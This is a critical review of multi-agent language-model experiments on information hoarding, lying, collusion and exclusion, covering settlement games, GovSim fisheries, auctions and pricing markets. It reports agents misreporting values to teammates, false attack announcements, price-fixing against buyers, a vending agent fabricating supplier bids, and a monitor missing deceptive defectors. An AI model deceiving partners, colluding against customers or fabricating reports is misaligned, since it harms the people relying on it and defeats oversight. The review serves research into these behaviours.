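A program checks each report against a log of what the sender has observed. If an agent accurately repeats a colleague's report about a region it has never visited, the program labels the message a fabrication. Shi chose this rule to catch agents that pass off second-hand information as their own observation. The rule probably counts most heavily against shared-goal agents, because they receive more reports that they could repeat.

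Another rule may mislabel honest messages. The program treats the word "found" as a sign that a report mentions a discovery, and it counts such a report as a fabrication unless the agent saw a discovery event. As written, the rule would penalize an agent in River that correctly said it had found the 4 units of water there at the start.

Relayed facts cannot explain all the fabrications. Before any agent had received a message, 15.3% of the first reports from shared-goal agents and 8.3% of those from rivals already counted as fabricated. By the last round, the figures were 31.8% and 41.3%, although the second is based on only 46 messages. Shi links the rise to growing pressure on the settlement, but late rounds also had more threats and were closer to the end of the game, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

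The program is much more lenient about omissions, labeling a message as one only if the agent saw an event and says that nothing notable happened. A report that mentions new water but leaves out an approaching drought counts as truthful, so the message figures miss much of the withholding that would matter to a teammate.

### The difficulty of measuring silence

Silent agents send no messages to check, so the figures for planned withholding depend on their private plans. Shi and colleagues describe the experiment as having "no prompts referencing deception or strategy". In every round, however, agents were prompted to consider what was in their interest to share or keep private, and then to write "your strategy, including what you will/won't share", which comes close to suggesting that they withhold something. All groups received the same prompt, so its wording alone cannot have produced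 the gap between them, but it may have strengthened the effect of the rival goal.

Another copy of GPT-5.4 then judged whether each plan matched the agent's behaviour. It received the plan and the labels on any messages, but not the agent's observations, so it could not tell whether an agent was hiding something important, such as a drought, or something trivial. In one of Shi's examples, a rival agent planned not to confirm its next move or its inventory and sent no message. The judge classified this as premeditated deception.

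Silence is deceptive when people expect a report and take its absence to mean there is nothing to tell. Reports in this game were optional, so silence implied little. An agent that hides its discoveries is better described as hoarding information than as deceiving others. An agent that only conceals its next move may not be withholding anything others need.

Many silences may not have been strategic. Rival agents sent nothing in at least 1,170 of their 2,000 agent-rounds, but the judge found planned withholding in only 458. In the other 700 or more silent agent-rounds, the agent may have had nothing to report or seen no benefit in speaking.

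The size of the effect also depends on how deception is classified. An appendix table in Shi's thesis gives planned deception rates of 42.35% for rival runs and 4.25% for shared-goal runs, compared with 24.65% and 4.75% in the main results. These appear to be the same runs, since the survival and message rates match, so a revised classifier probably explains the difference. In both versions, rival agents planned to withhold information much more often than agents with a shared goal.

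In the same table, messages among GPT-5.4-mini agents fell from 0.80 per round with a shared goal to 0.21 with rival goals, which makes it less likely that the result is specific to one model. But both models come from OpenAI, and both ran at low reasoning effort in these comparisons.

Private plans still have some value as evidence. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) argues that such text is informative when a change in the experiment shifts both the stated reasoning and the behaviour. Both changed here, as rival goals increased plans to withhold and halved the number of messages.

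A more direct measure would be for the program to check, for each drought or discovery that only one agent saw, whether that agent told anyone while the information was still useful. This check would not need the plans, and it would distinguish an agent that withheld information from one that had nothing to share.

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) compares what agents wrote in public and in private. Three agents with different clues bet on the answer to a yes/no question. They could leave private notes for their future selves and, in some markets, post public comments. An agent that reveals a clue too early may lose the chance to profit from it. In 99% of markets, the agents' public comments were on average shorter than their private notes, which Galanis counts as hoarding.

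Length is a weak measure because notes that work through a problem are naturally longer than an announcement. Telling agents to consider future as well as immediate profits did not change how much they hid. They also revealed their clues more often in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even in nine-round markets, where rounds 3 and 6 had no special importance. Galanis takes this as a sign that the agents were not planning ahead.

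### A scout that has to report

In the settlement, an agent could withhold a fact by sending nothing, but Huang and colleagues tested an agent whose role was to pass information on. Two drones explore a grid whose cells are worth between −1 and 2 points. In each of four rounds, a coordinator sends the first drone four target cells with their true values. The first drone forwards them to the second, which has no other source of information. The second drone then chooses a cell, and the first takes one of those left. Each drone's main objective is to maximize the team's total score, and its secondary objective is to maximize its own.

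Over eight trials, the first drone misreported 72 of 128 values, or 56.25%. The share per trial ranged from 37.5% to 75%. It most often reported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2.

In the trial that Huang and colleagues describe in detail, every round offered one cell worth 2 points and one worth 1. Each time, the first drone overstated the value of the worse cell and understated that of the better one. The second drone took the worse cell, leaving the better one for the first. Over the four rounds, the first drone earned 8 points and the second earned 4. With honest reports, the second drone could have taken the better cell each time, which would have reversed the scores but left the team's total at 12.

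The lies in this trial therefore did not lower the team's total, and they fit the drone's objectives exactly, because its second objective rewarded it for misleading its partner whenever the total stayed the same. This is evidence that a small individual incentive can lead to lying within a team, but not that the drone put itself before the team.

All eight trials used the same pair of objectives, so they cannot show how often the drone would misreport values if only the team's score mattered. Copying errors could account for some of the 72 false reports, but they are unlikely to explain such consistent swaps. Huang and colleagues call the risk "strategic information withholding or misreporting", but their rate counts only wrong values, not withheld information.

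### Giving the secret away

A model with a reason to conceal information may still fail to do so. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu, 2025) tests this with The Chameleon, a party game, using four players and lists of 16 words. Three players know which word is the secret one. The fourth, the chameleon, does not, and the others don't know who the chameleon is. Each player gives a one-word clue, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. The chameleon wins if the vote picks someone else, or if it is caught but guesses the secret word.

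A good clue has to convince the other informed players without helping the chameleon. Informed players win if they identify the chameleon and it then guesses wrong. If their clues revealed nothing and they voted at random, they would identify the chameleon a quarter of the time and it would then guess wrong 15 times out of 16, so they would win about 23% of games.

The table shows the results of 100 games for each model, with copies of the same model in all four seats.

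| Model | Chameleon identified | Correct guess after identification | Informed players won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% |

Every model identified the chameleon more often than chance but won less often than players who revealed nothing would have. The first informed player usually gave away most of the information about the secret word. A GPT-4.1 chameleon could guess the word about 85% of the time from that player's clue alone, and about 95% of the time from all the clues together.

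GPT-5's complete failure is partly due to its own skill at guessing, since it also played the chameleon. Each of the other models won between 1% and 6% of games as the informed players against a GPT-5 chameleon.

Players can do better than giving uninformative clues. Karabag and colleagues analyse a strategy, agreed in advance, in which each clue rules out a few words and leaves the rest equally likely. The chameleon doesn't know the secret word, so its clue may rule that word out and expose the chameleon. With four players and 15 words, their formula gives the informed players a win rate of at least a third. This is a demanding standard for the models, which had no chance to agree on a code, but reaching the 23% benchmark requires no such coordination.

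Settlement agents could hide information more easily than Chameleon players. They could stay silent about a discovery or tell one partner privately, whereas a Chameleon player has to speak, and its allies and its opponent hear the same word. The models tested in Chameleon were also older than GPT-5.4. Their leaks are therefore compatible with hoarding in the settlement, and look more like an inability to conceal information than a willingness to share it.

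Attempts to make the models more secretive support this interpretation. When Karabag and colleagues told Llama's informed players to be as cryptic as possible, the chameleon's guessing success fell from 86% to 68%. But the players identified the chameleon half as often, and their win rate rose only from 6% to 7%. Qwen3's rose from 11% to 13%.

The researchers then changed the models' internal activity directly. They recorded it under instructions to reveal more and to reveal less, calculated the average difference, and added a multiple of that difference while the model chose its clue. After being identified, Llama's chameleon now guessed correctly 48% of the time and Qwen3's 56%. The informed players won 11% of games with Llama and 18% with Qwen3, closer to the 23% benchmark but still below it.

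## Fishing from a common stock

In the settlement, agents had to put supplies into a shared store. Most research on shared resources instead tests whether agents can avoid taking too much from a common-pool resource, a stock, such as fish in a lake, that anyone can draw on and that overuse destroys. Much of this research uses GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*.

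In GovSim, five agents, usually copies of one model, fish the same lake for up to 12 months. Each month they choose their catches privately. The program carries out all five choices at once and announces who caught what, and the agents then talk freely. Since everyone sees every catch, there is little information to hoard, so GovSim mainly tests restraint.

### One month at the lake

The lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. After each harvest, the remaining stock doubles, up to that limit, so it doesn't shrink if the agents catch no more than half of it. From a full lake, they can take 50 tons, or 10 each. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses.

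Suppose four agents take 10 tons each and the fifth takes 20. The catch of 60 leaves 40 tons, which grow back to 80. For the lake to refill, the group can now catch only 30 tons. If the greedy agent goes back to taking 10, the other four can take only 5 each. Together they lose 20 tons because it took an extra 10.

If nobody cuts back, the greedy agent ends up with less fish than it could have had. A second month of the same catches leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40, but in the third month the agents try to catch 60. The greedy agent's total is at most 60 tons, half of the 120 it could have caught by taking 10 every month.

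The fishery is therefore mixed-motive. Five agents can catch 600 tons in a year, or 100 if they empty the lake at the first harvest, so they all gain from restraint but compete over who has to hold back. Each agent's reward is its own catch, but even a selfish agent with some foresight wants the lake to survive.

A relative reward would change this. If the greedy agent gets its full 20 tons in the third month, it finishes with 60 and the others with 25 each. It has ruined the fishery and halved its own income, but it leads by 35 tons, whereas restraint would have given it no lead. Unlike the rivals in the settlement, agents in the GovSim experiments below earned nothing for finishing ahead. Overfishing in these experiments can reveal greed, poor foresight or poor coordination, but it is weak evidence about pure rivalry.

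### The original results

Piatti and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on the fishery and on two scenarios with the same mathematics, a shared pasture and a polluted river. Over 15 runs per model, GPT-4o kept the resource going for all 12 months in 53% of runs, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4-turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. Eight other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, never did. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

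Many of the failures happened before the agents had communicated. Llama-3-70B agents, for instance, collected an average of 20 units each and survived one month, so they must have taken all 100 units at the first harvest.

The models' limited reasoning ability explains much of this. Piatti and colleagues gave each model separate problems, such as working out the sustainable catch given a belief about what others would take. Accuracy on those problems accounted for 82% of the variation in survival time between models. When the models chose a harvest without a group, even the best chose a sustainable amount only 30% of the time.

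The stronger models, the four with survival rates above 10%, overused the resource by 22% more without discussion. In most conversations, the agents agreed on a limit at or below the sustainable catch. An agent that had taken more than its share usually avoided the subject, but the others had already seen its catch.

Talking helps partly because it settles who takes what. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, ran GovSim without discussion. The total gain was 207 when each agent predicted the others' behaviour and responded to its prediction, and 400 when each agent instead worked out a division of the resource from the situation they all saw and took the share that matched its role. The payoff rules were the same in both cases, so a poor result without discussion need not mean that agents are selfish.

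Piatti and colleagues also tried universalization, the idea from moral philosophy of judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. On average, groups survived four months longer and each agent gained 29 more units. But the stated amount was the sustainable limit, which weaker models had trouble calculating, so the improvement may have come more from being given that number than from the moral principle.

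In another test, an agent instructed to maximize its own profit joined four established GPT-4o agents after three months. The survival rate fell from 53% (8 of 15 runs) to 33% (5 of 15), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Piatti and colleagues describe a successful run in which the newcomer overfished at first and cut back after the others talked to it.

### The 2025 reproduction

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model and added newer models. The table shows how many months each group survived on average.

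| Model | Ordinary prompt | With universalization |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |

The pattern matches the original, and one added sentence was enough to rescue four models that had otherwise collapsed almost at once.

Curvo and colleagues also turned the fishery into a shared house in which agents have to remove rubbish before it makes the place unlivable. The two games are mathematically equivalent, but Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o-mini and most of the other models that had failed at fishing lasted 12 months in the house. Curvo and colleagues suggest that the agents try harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. A simpler explanation may be that agents overdo the obvious action, which empties the lake when they are fishing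 but keeps the house clean when they are removing rubbish. Under either explanation, a collapsed fishery is weak evidence that the agents are greedy.

In mixed groups, stronger models restrained weaker ones if the lake survived the first harvest. A single GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents overfished in the first month but cut its catch after the discussion. That group lasted 12 months in every run. Groups with two GPT-4o-mini agents survived in one run in three, and with three or four the lake collapsed almost immediately.

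### Newer models

By 2026, some models could manage the fishery perfectly and others still could not. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models in a version where each agent needs 7 tons per round and starves, leaving the game permanently, if its catch and savings fall short. A full lake can supply 50 tons, more than the 35 that five agents need, but only 52.5% of groups completed 12 rounds without an agent starving.

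GPT-5.4 Mini did so in all five of its runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, and its lake collapsed after an average of 2.6 rounds. Mistral Large 3's groups failed because they caught too little, not because they were greedy. They never exceeded the sustainable catch, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents caught enough to survive.

Rehm also let agents write and vote on laws, such as catch limits. The share of groups that avoided starvation rose to 75%, but the increase was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

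### Friends and enemies

Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, came closer to testing rivalry. They kept the payoffs the same and told the agents how each regarded the others. In one version, every pair had an attitude score from −1 (hostility and resentment) to 1 (kindness and affection). Other versions described trust or influence. The prompt told agents to consider these relationships in all their decisions.

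Four models and three kinds of relationship gave 12 comparisons between friendly and hostile groups of three. Friendly groups managed the lake better in 11, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 10. For GPT-4.1, the gap was over 80 points on a 100-point index of survival, restraint, catch and equality. Hostile language can therefore ruin a fishery even when agents earn nothing by harming each other.

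Friendly language did not reliably improve on leaving relationships unmentioned, though. Even telling agents that their relationships were neutral lowered the score in 11 of 12 comparisons, so part of the harm may come from mentioning relationships at all. The agents were also instructed to take hostility into account, so their behaviour was not spontaneous.

In some groups, two agents were friends and both disliked the third. This setup comes close to assigning an exclusionary coalition, but Shen and colleagues scored each group as a whole, so we can't tell from their scores whether the two friends fished at the outsider's expense.

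### A planted defector

In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how much damage one uncooperative agent can do. They put one such agent into each group of four. They designed these uncooperative agents around six kinds of behaviour: greed, deception, threats, punishment, moving first to claim resources, and panic buying.

All of this behaviour was prompted and did not emerge from the game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote several month-by-month plans for the chosen behaviour, rejected any that did not fit it, scored the rest and revised the best one as the game went on. Plans scored higher for being profitable, persuasive and hard to detect. The plan then became part of the agent's prompt. For the greedy type, the prompt also included an instruction to maximize personal gain and ignore sustainability.

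All groups of GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini lasted 12 months without a defector. With one, GPT-5-mini groups lasted 6.0 months on average and 20% reached the end, while GPT-4.1-mini groups averaged 5.2 months and none reached the end. Mistral-7B groups collapsed in the first month with or without a defector. Greedy agents and those that moved first destroyed the resource fastest. Punishers did the least damage because they overfished only after another agent had.

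Kulshreshtha and colleagues then had another model read the conversations and name the uncooperative agent. This monitor usually caught agents that made threats or were openly greedy, but mostly missed deception and panic buying. The experiment measures how fragile these groups are and how well a monitor can protect them, but not how often agents defect on their own.

### Threats that agents did not carry out

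In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) put agents into a game with open conflict. Twenty GPT-5-mini agents each control polluting industry, green industry and military force. Polluting industry uses up a shared biosphere, as does any military force that green industry does not offset. An agent can attack a weaker neighbour and take its industry. The game lasts up to 40 turns, and everyone loses if the biosphere runs out. Otherwise, the agents that survive to the end win together, or one agent wins alone by eliminating all the others.

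The prompt misled the agents by telling them that green industry could regenerate the biosphere. In fact it could only slow the decline.

In most runs, agents also announced to their neighbours whom they would attack next turn, if anyone. Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 announcements with what the agents did, and found that 44% were false when the prompt did not mention lying and 65% when it permitted lying. Most false announcements were either bluffs, in which the agent attacked nobody, or diversions, in which it attacked somebody else. Permission to lie raised diversions from 17% to 34% of announcements. Agents promised peace and then attacked in only 0.4% to 2% of cases.

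These rates probably overstate lying. Agents act a turn after their announcements, and by then the target may have armed itself or lost its industry to another attacker. An agent that changes its mind for such a reason still counts as a liar. The low rate of broken peace promises is also hard to interpret, because it is a share of all announcements. If agents seldom promised peace, the rate could be this low even if they broke many of those promises.

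The false belief about regeneration was present in every condition, so the experiment cannot show whether it contributed to the lying. In one test, the program told agents how much of the biosphere remained, and the rate of false announcements stayed between 65% and 70%. Bhandary and colleagues write in their abstract that this information reduced depletion, but agents that started with a large biosphere preserved 57% of it when they knew its size and 73% when they didn't.

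Announcements cut the share of runs in which the biosphere ran out from 40% to 7%, but the share of agents that survived also fell, from 65% to 35%. Bhandary and colleagues suggest that announcements concentrated the attacks, eliminating many agents while a core group survived on a healthier planet. That resembles exclusion, but they did not test whether the survivors had coordinated against the rest.

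### Paying to punish

People often protect a shared resource by punishing those who abuse it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would do the same in a public goods game, where they contribute to a common fund instead of drawing on a stock.

Seven agents play 15 rounds without talking. In each round, every agent has 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. The program multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally. If all seven are in one group, a contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that gave it. Each agent therefore does best by contributing nothing, although each would end the round with 12 more tokens if everyone contributed everything than if no one contributed.

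Before contributing, each agent chooses between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, a member can spend one token to give another member one token or to remove three of that member's tokens. The table compares the models with people who played a similar game. A free rider is an agent that contributes five tokens or fewer.

| Players | Average contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riders |
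|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% in final rounds | close to 0% in final rounds |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% |
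| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% |

The five at the bottom, all reasoning models, contributed less than the other models, but not all of them were free riders. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly contributed a fixed amount of around 10 tokens. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run, so o1-mini is the only clear free rider with repeated runs.

Its explanations suggest why. One o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Agents in groups where cooperation collapsed were 63 percentage points less likely to give cooperative reasons than agents in groups where it grew, and 32 points more likely to appeal to the Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. In this game, that means nobody contributes. The prompt did not give the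 agents a goal, so the reasoning models may have treated the game as a textbook exercise in maximizing their own payoff.

People in the earlier study punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. At high effort, o3-mini earned about 37 tokens per round, fewer than the 40 that each agent would have had if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. This is probably because each punishment destroys four tokens, one from the punisher and three from its target.

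### Voting to exile a member

Rehm's agents could impose a harsher sanction, since their laws could expel a member. The instructions listed membership among the things a law could change but did not recommend changing it. In the scarcest version of the game, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 tons per round, enough for four agents.

Across all versions, 17% of the 2,171 proposed laws would have immediately removed members named on the ballot. Only 1.6% of these passed, compared with 35% of proposed catch limits. Under the worst scarcity, one group in 40 completed the game without starvation. It had passed a law that removed four of its five members, including the law's author. Three of those four had voted for it, which is closer to collective self-sacrifice than to an exclusionary coalition.

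Agents were far more willing to approve a future removal than an immediate one. Rehm took a law from one of the games and varied when it would take effect. Voters approved it 8% of the time when it would immediately remove a member named on the ballot, and 55% of the time when it would remove someone only in a later round and the ballot named nobody. Most mentioned the removal when explaining their votes, so they had not overlooked it.

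The wording of the prompt also affected whether agents approved removals. Under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. A note about their duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note telling them to act in their own interest cut it to 2.5%. Averaged over all levels of scarcity, the self-interest note also raised approval for removing someone else by 13 percentage points.

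Extended reasoning seemed to hurt cooperation in the public goods game, but here it raised the share of groups that avoided starvation under the worst scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5% (11 of 40). All 11 did so by removing members. Rehm got the same success rate without extended reasoning by giving groups 100 tons of savings to distribute. Agents then almost stopped proposing exile, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members.

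## Sellers, bidders and negotiators

Restraint at the lake helped every agent, but when sellers show restraint by keeping prices high, they gain and their customers pay more. A price-fixing group of sellers is therefore an exclusionary coalition against buyers, and it can form even when each seller aims only to maximize its own profit.

### Price wars and price floors

Economists study this with the Bertrand game, in which sellers set prices at the same time and buyers choose the cheapest. Suppose two sellers pay 10 for each unit, and buyers take 100 units per round at any price up to 20. If both charge 20, each sells 50 units and earns 500. If only one drops to 19, it sells all 100 units and earns 900. The other then has a reason to charge 18, and they can keep undercutting each other until the price is barely above 10 and neither earns much.

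A seller who undercuts gains 400 in that round but loses 500 in every later round of the price war. Keeping to a floor of 20 is therefore more profitable if the game will last at least one more round. With eight sellers, each earns only 125 at the floor, so undercutting gains 775, and keeping to the floor is more profitable only if at least seven rounds remain.

Price-fixing benefits the two sellers because they aim for profit more than for beating each other. Rewarding each seller for its lead over the other would undermine the price floor. They would earn no reward if both charged 20, while one that undercut the other would gain a lead of 900.

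Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes Bertrand games with three to eight agents, each maximizing its own profit and paying the same wholesale price. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct messages, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

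Identical prices alone do not prove collusion, because a price war also ends with everyone charging the same. Anthropic says the silent agents colluded but does not give their prices, so it is unclear how much buyers overpaid.

Agreements can also be short-lived. The company Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year and let them email each other under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times, Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that it fabricated supplier bids.

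### Price-fixing in an auction

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* compares 13 models in a simulated auction with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. Agents submitted sealed bids and asks, and each matched pair traded at the midpoint of its bid and ask. The agents' goal was to maximize cumulative profit. They could send messages, but the prompt did not suggest any use for them.

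OpenAI's o3 then read the logs and rated how illegal the conduct was on a 10-point scale. The table shows how often each model's games scored 7 or more.

| Developer | Model | Games scoring 7 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen-3 235B | 57% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 36% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | 32% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 71% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | 26% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
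| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 47% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 62% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 51% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 23% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 75% |
| xAI | Grok 3 Mini | 30% |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 19% |

The quoted messages leave little doubt that many sellers tried to fix prices by proposing minimum asks and taking turns at winning. The exact rates are less certain because they depend on the judgement of a single model, which was also one of the players. An agent could also score highly for a proposal that the others ignored, so the scores don't measure how much the schemes raised prices.

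The prompt described each agent as purely an execution algorithm and said that another system handled risk checks, which may have given agents less reason to consider whether an agreement was legal.

In some games, sellers could not message each other, and some made deals with buyers instead. Claude Opus 4 arranged to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at the midpoint, 52. Agreeing on a price is ordinary bargaining, but if the auction matches the highest bids with the lowest asks first, as such auctions usually do, a high bid and a low ask also put both partners ahead of their competitors without changing the price of their trade. A DeepSeek-R1 seller told its buyer to "undercut others" in this way. These pairs resemble exclusionary coalitions more closely than an open offer to all sellers does.

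It is unclear whether telling agents not to collude would help. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested this with pairs of firms that choose how much to produce. According to a summary in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, but an external enforcement mechanism did. However, *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5-mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion.

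### Dividing a market

Sellers can also avoid competing by each taking a different product. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) set up two firms that could each sell two products but could not communicate. Both firms ran on the same model, and each chose its quantities for 50 rounds to maximize its long-run profit. Each product's price was 100 minus half its total supply. In the main version, one firm could make the first product for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed.

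If each firm chooses its most profitable quantities given the other's output, it makes about 46.7 units of the product that costs it less to make and 26.7 of the other. Both products sell for 63.33, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm makes only its lower-cost product, it can sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800 per round. A firm that re-entered the other market would gain at most 200 in that round, but it would then earn 356 less per round if full competition returned.

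Lin and colleagues measured concentration by squaring the firms' market shares and adding them, which gives 0.5 for an equal split between two firms and 1 for a monopoly. In one GPT-4.1 run, concentration reached 1 for both products. The benefit to consumers fell to 73% of its competitive level, close to the 67% expected under two profit-maximizing monopolists.

Some specialization is efficient when costs differ, but the firms also ended up dividing the market in a run where the costs were 49 and 50, and a saving of 1 per unit can hardly explain that. Many of the six models tested divided the market, but only a few also restricted production enough to hurt consumers. Lin and colleagues take the firms' failure to re-enter as a sign that they expected retaliation, but the firms may simply have kept doing what had been profitable.

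### Coalition or similar reasoning?

Copies of a model often make the same choice without coordinating. In one of Anthropic's coding experiments, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of the code the same name. Sellers that run on the same model might also match prices without coordinating.

Lee tested this over 200 periods with four sellers that did not communicate, using small models with little or no reasoning. Every Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agent opened at exactly 3.00 and every Claude Haiku 4.5 agent at 2.50, while the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. In four of the 20 all-Gemini markets, the price stayed at 3.00, which looked like a cartel but came from a habit the agents shared. The high price drove away so many buyers that each seller earned less than half its competitive profit, yet the agents described a stable cooperative equilibrium in their notes.

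However, similarity between sellers cannot explain all the high prices. All-Gemini markets averaged 0.72 and all-Claude markets 0.79 on an index where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits. Markets with two sellers from each averaged 0.92. Markets with one seller each from Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek averaged 0.02, compared with 0.40 across the four single-model markets. Neither effect of mixing models remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

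Keppo and colleagues provide better evidence that agents respond to strategic incentives. Two DeepSeek-R1 agents with long-term profit goals set prices 22% above the competitive level, while two with short-term goals priced competitively. Both pairs used the same model, so similarity between the agents alone cannot explain the difference. Among sellers with long-term goals, the markup was 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion* also finds that silent coordination among bidders gives way to competition as their number grows.

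The format of market information also affects how agents set prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found in *How language model agents reshape price competition* that agents could keep prices high when they saw the raw history of rivals' prices and set a new price every period. Agents that saw summaries and only occasionally updated a range of likely prices moved towards competition. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal connotations.

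*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes "autonomous algorithmic collusion" as algorithms producing prices above the competitive level without a human plan to collude. Silent matching at a high price fits that description. Calling it a coalition also requires evidence of coordination, such as sellers holding a price because they expect others to respond if they undercut. Lee's data only weakly support this. After the first 30 periods, Gemini agents cut their price following 22% of new undercuts, and Claude agents following 18%. An experimenter could test for coordination directly by forcing one seller to undercut and recording whether the others retaliate and later return to the high price.

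### Bluffing bidders

Bidders have a reason to conceal how much they would pay. *Do Language Models Deceive?* reports that models deceived in 44% of competitive interactions in simulated art auctions, without being instructed to. The models classified their own tactics, which included feigning disinterest and misdirecting others. Their private reasoning differed from what they told other bidders.

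A model's label for its own behaviour is weak evidence of intent, especially since feigned disinterest is a familiar bargaining tactic that the model may have learned to name. Keeping a maximum price private is not lying. A rate of deception in competitive interactions cannot show that competition caused the deception unless it is compared with the rate in non-competitive ones.

*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a much higher rate, above 84%, among agents bidding for work whose prompt did not mention deception. Allowing GPT-5 to deceive raised its deception density from 0.64 to 0.78 but did not help it win. The gap between 44% and 84% probably reflects different tasks and definitions as much as different models.

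*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that a well-known experiment with a simulated stock trader shows a model can produce a coherent sequence of deceptive acts, but that the prompt supplied the role and the goal behind them. Similarly, a model that plays a bidder may bluff without being told to, but the experimenter has given it a reason to bluff.

### Deals that leave a party out

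Negotiators can withhold private information and make deals at someone else's expense. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023), six parties negotiated five issues in a project such as an airport. Each party had private scores for the options and a minimum total it would accept. A deal passed if it met the minimums of at least five parties, including the project's leader and its funder.

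The agents were told not to reveal their scores, so both their silence and their leaks reflect how well they followed instructions. GPT-4 leaked scores in none of its answers, GPT-3.5 in 25% and Llama-2-70B in 22%. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025), a replication with other models, found that small models often left out the tags separating private plans from public statements, which could make the plans public by accident.

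GPT-4 groups reached a passing deal in 81% of games. The deal met all six parties' minimums in 33% of games and left one party short in 48%. Only 12 of the roughly 55 possible passing deals met every minimum, so the shortfalls do not show that the other five parties joined forces against the sixth. A passing deal picked at random would meet all six minimums 22% of the time, while the passing deals that GPT-4 groups reached met them 41% of the time.

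The leader also had unusual power. García and colleagues point out that it alone proposed the final deal, and that the program cast the other parties' votes by comparing each party's score with its minimum. In many versions, a leader that never spoke to the others did about as well as one that negotiated. So a party could lose out because the leader misjudged its interests, even if no other parties had allied against it.

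Abdelnabi and colleagues also told one agent to sabotage the negotiation by isolating another party. When they specified which party to isolate, that party scored lower in the final deal, especially if the saboteur's preferences matched those of the leader and funder. This is an exclusionary coalition, but the agent was following the experimenters' instructions.

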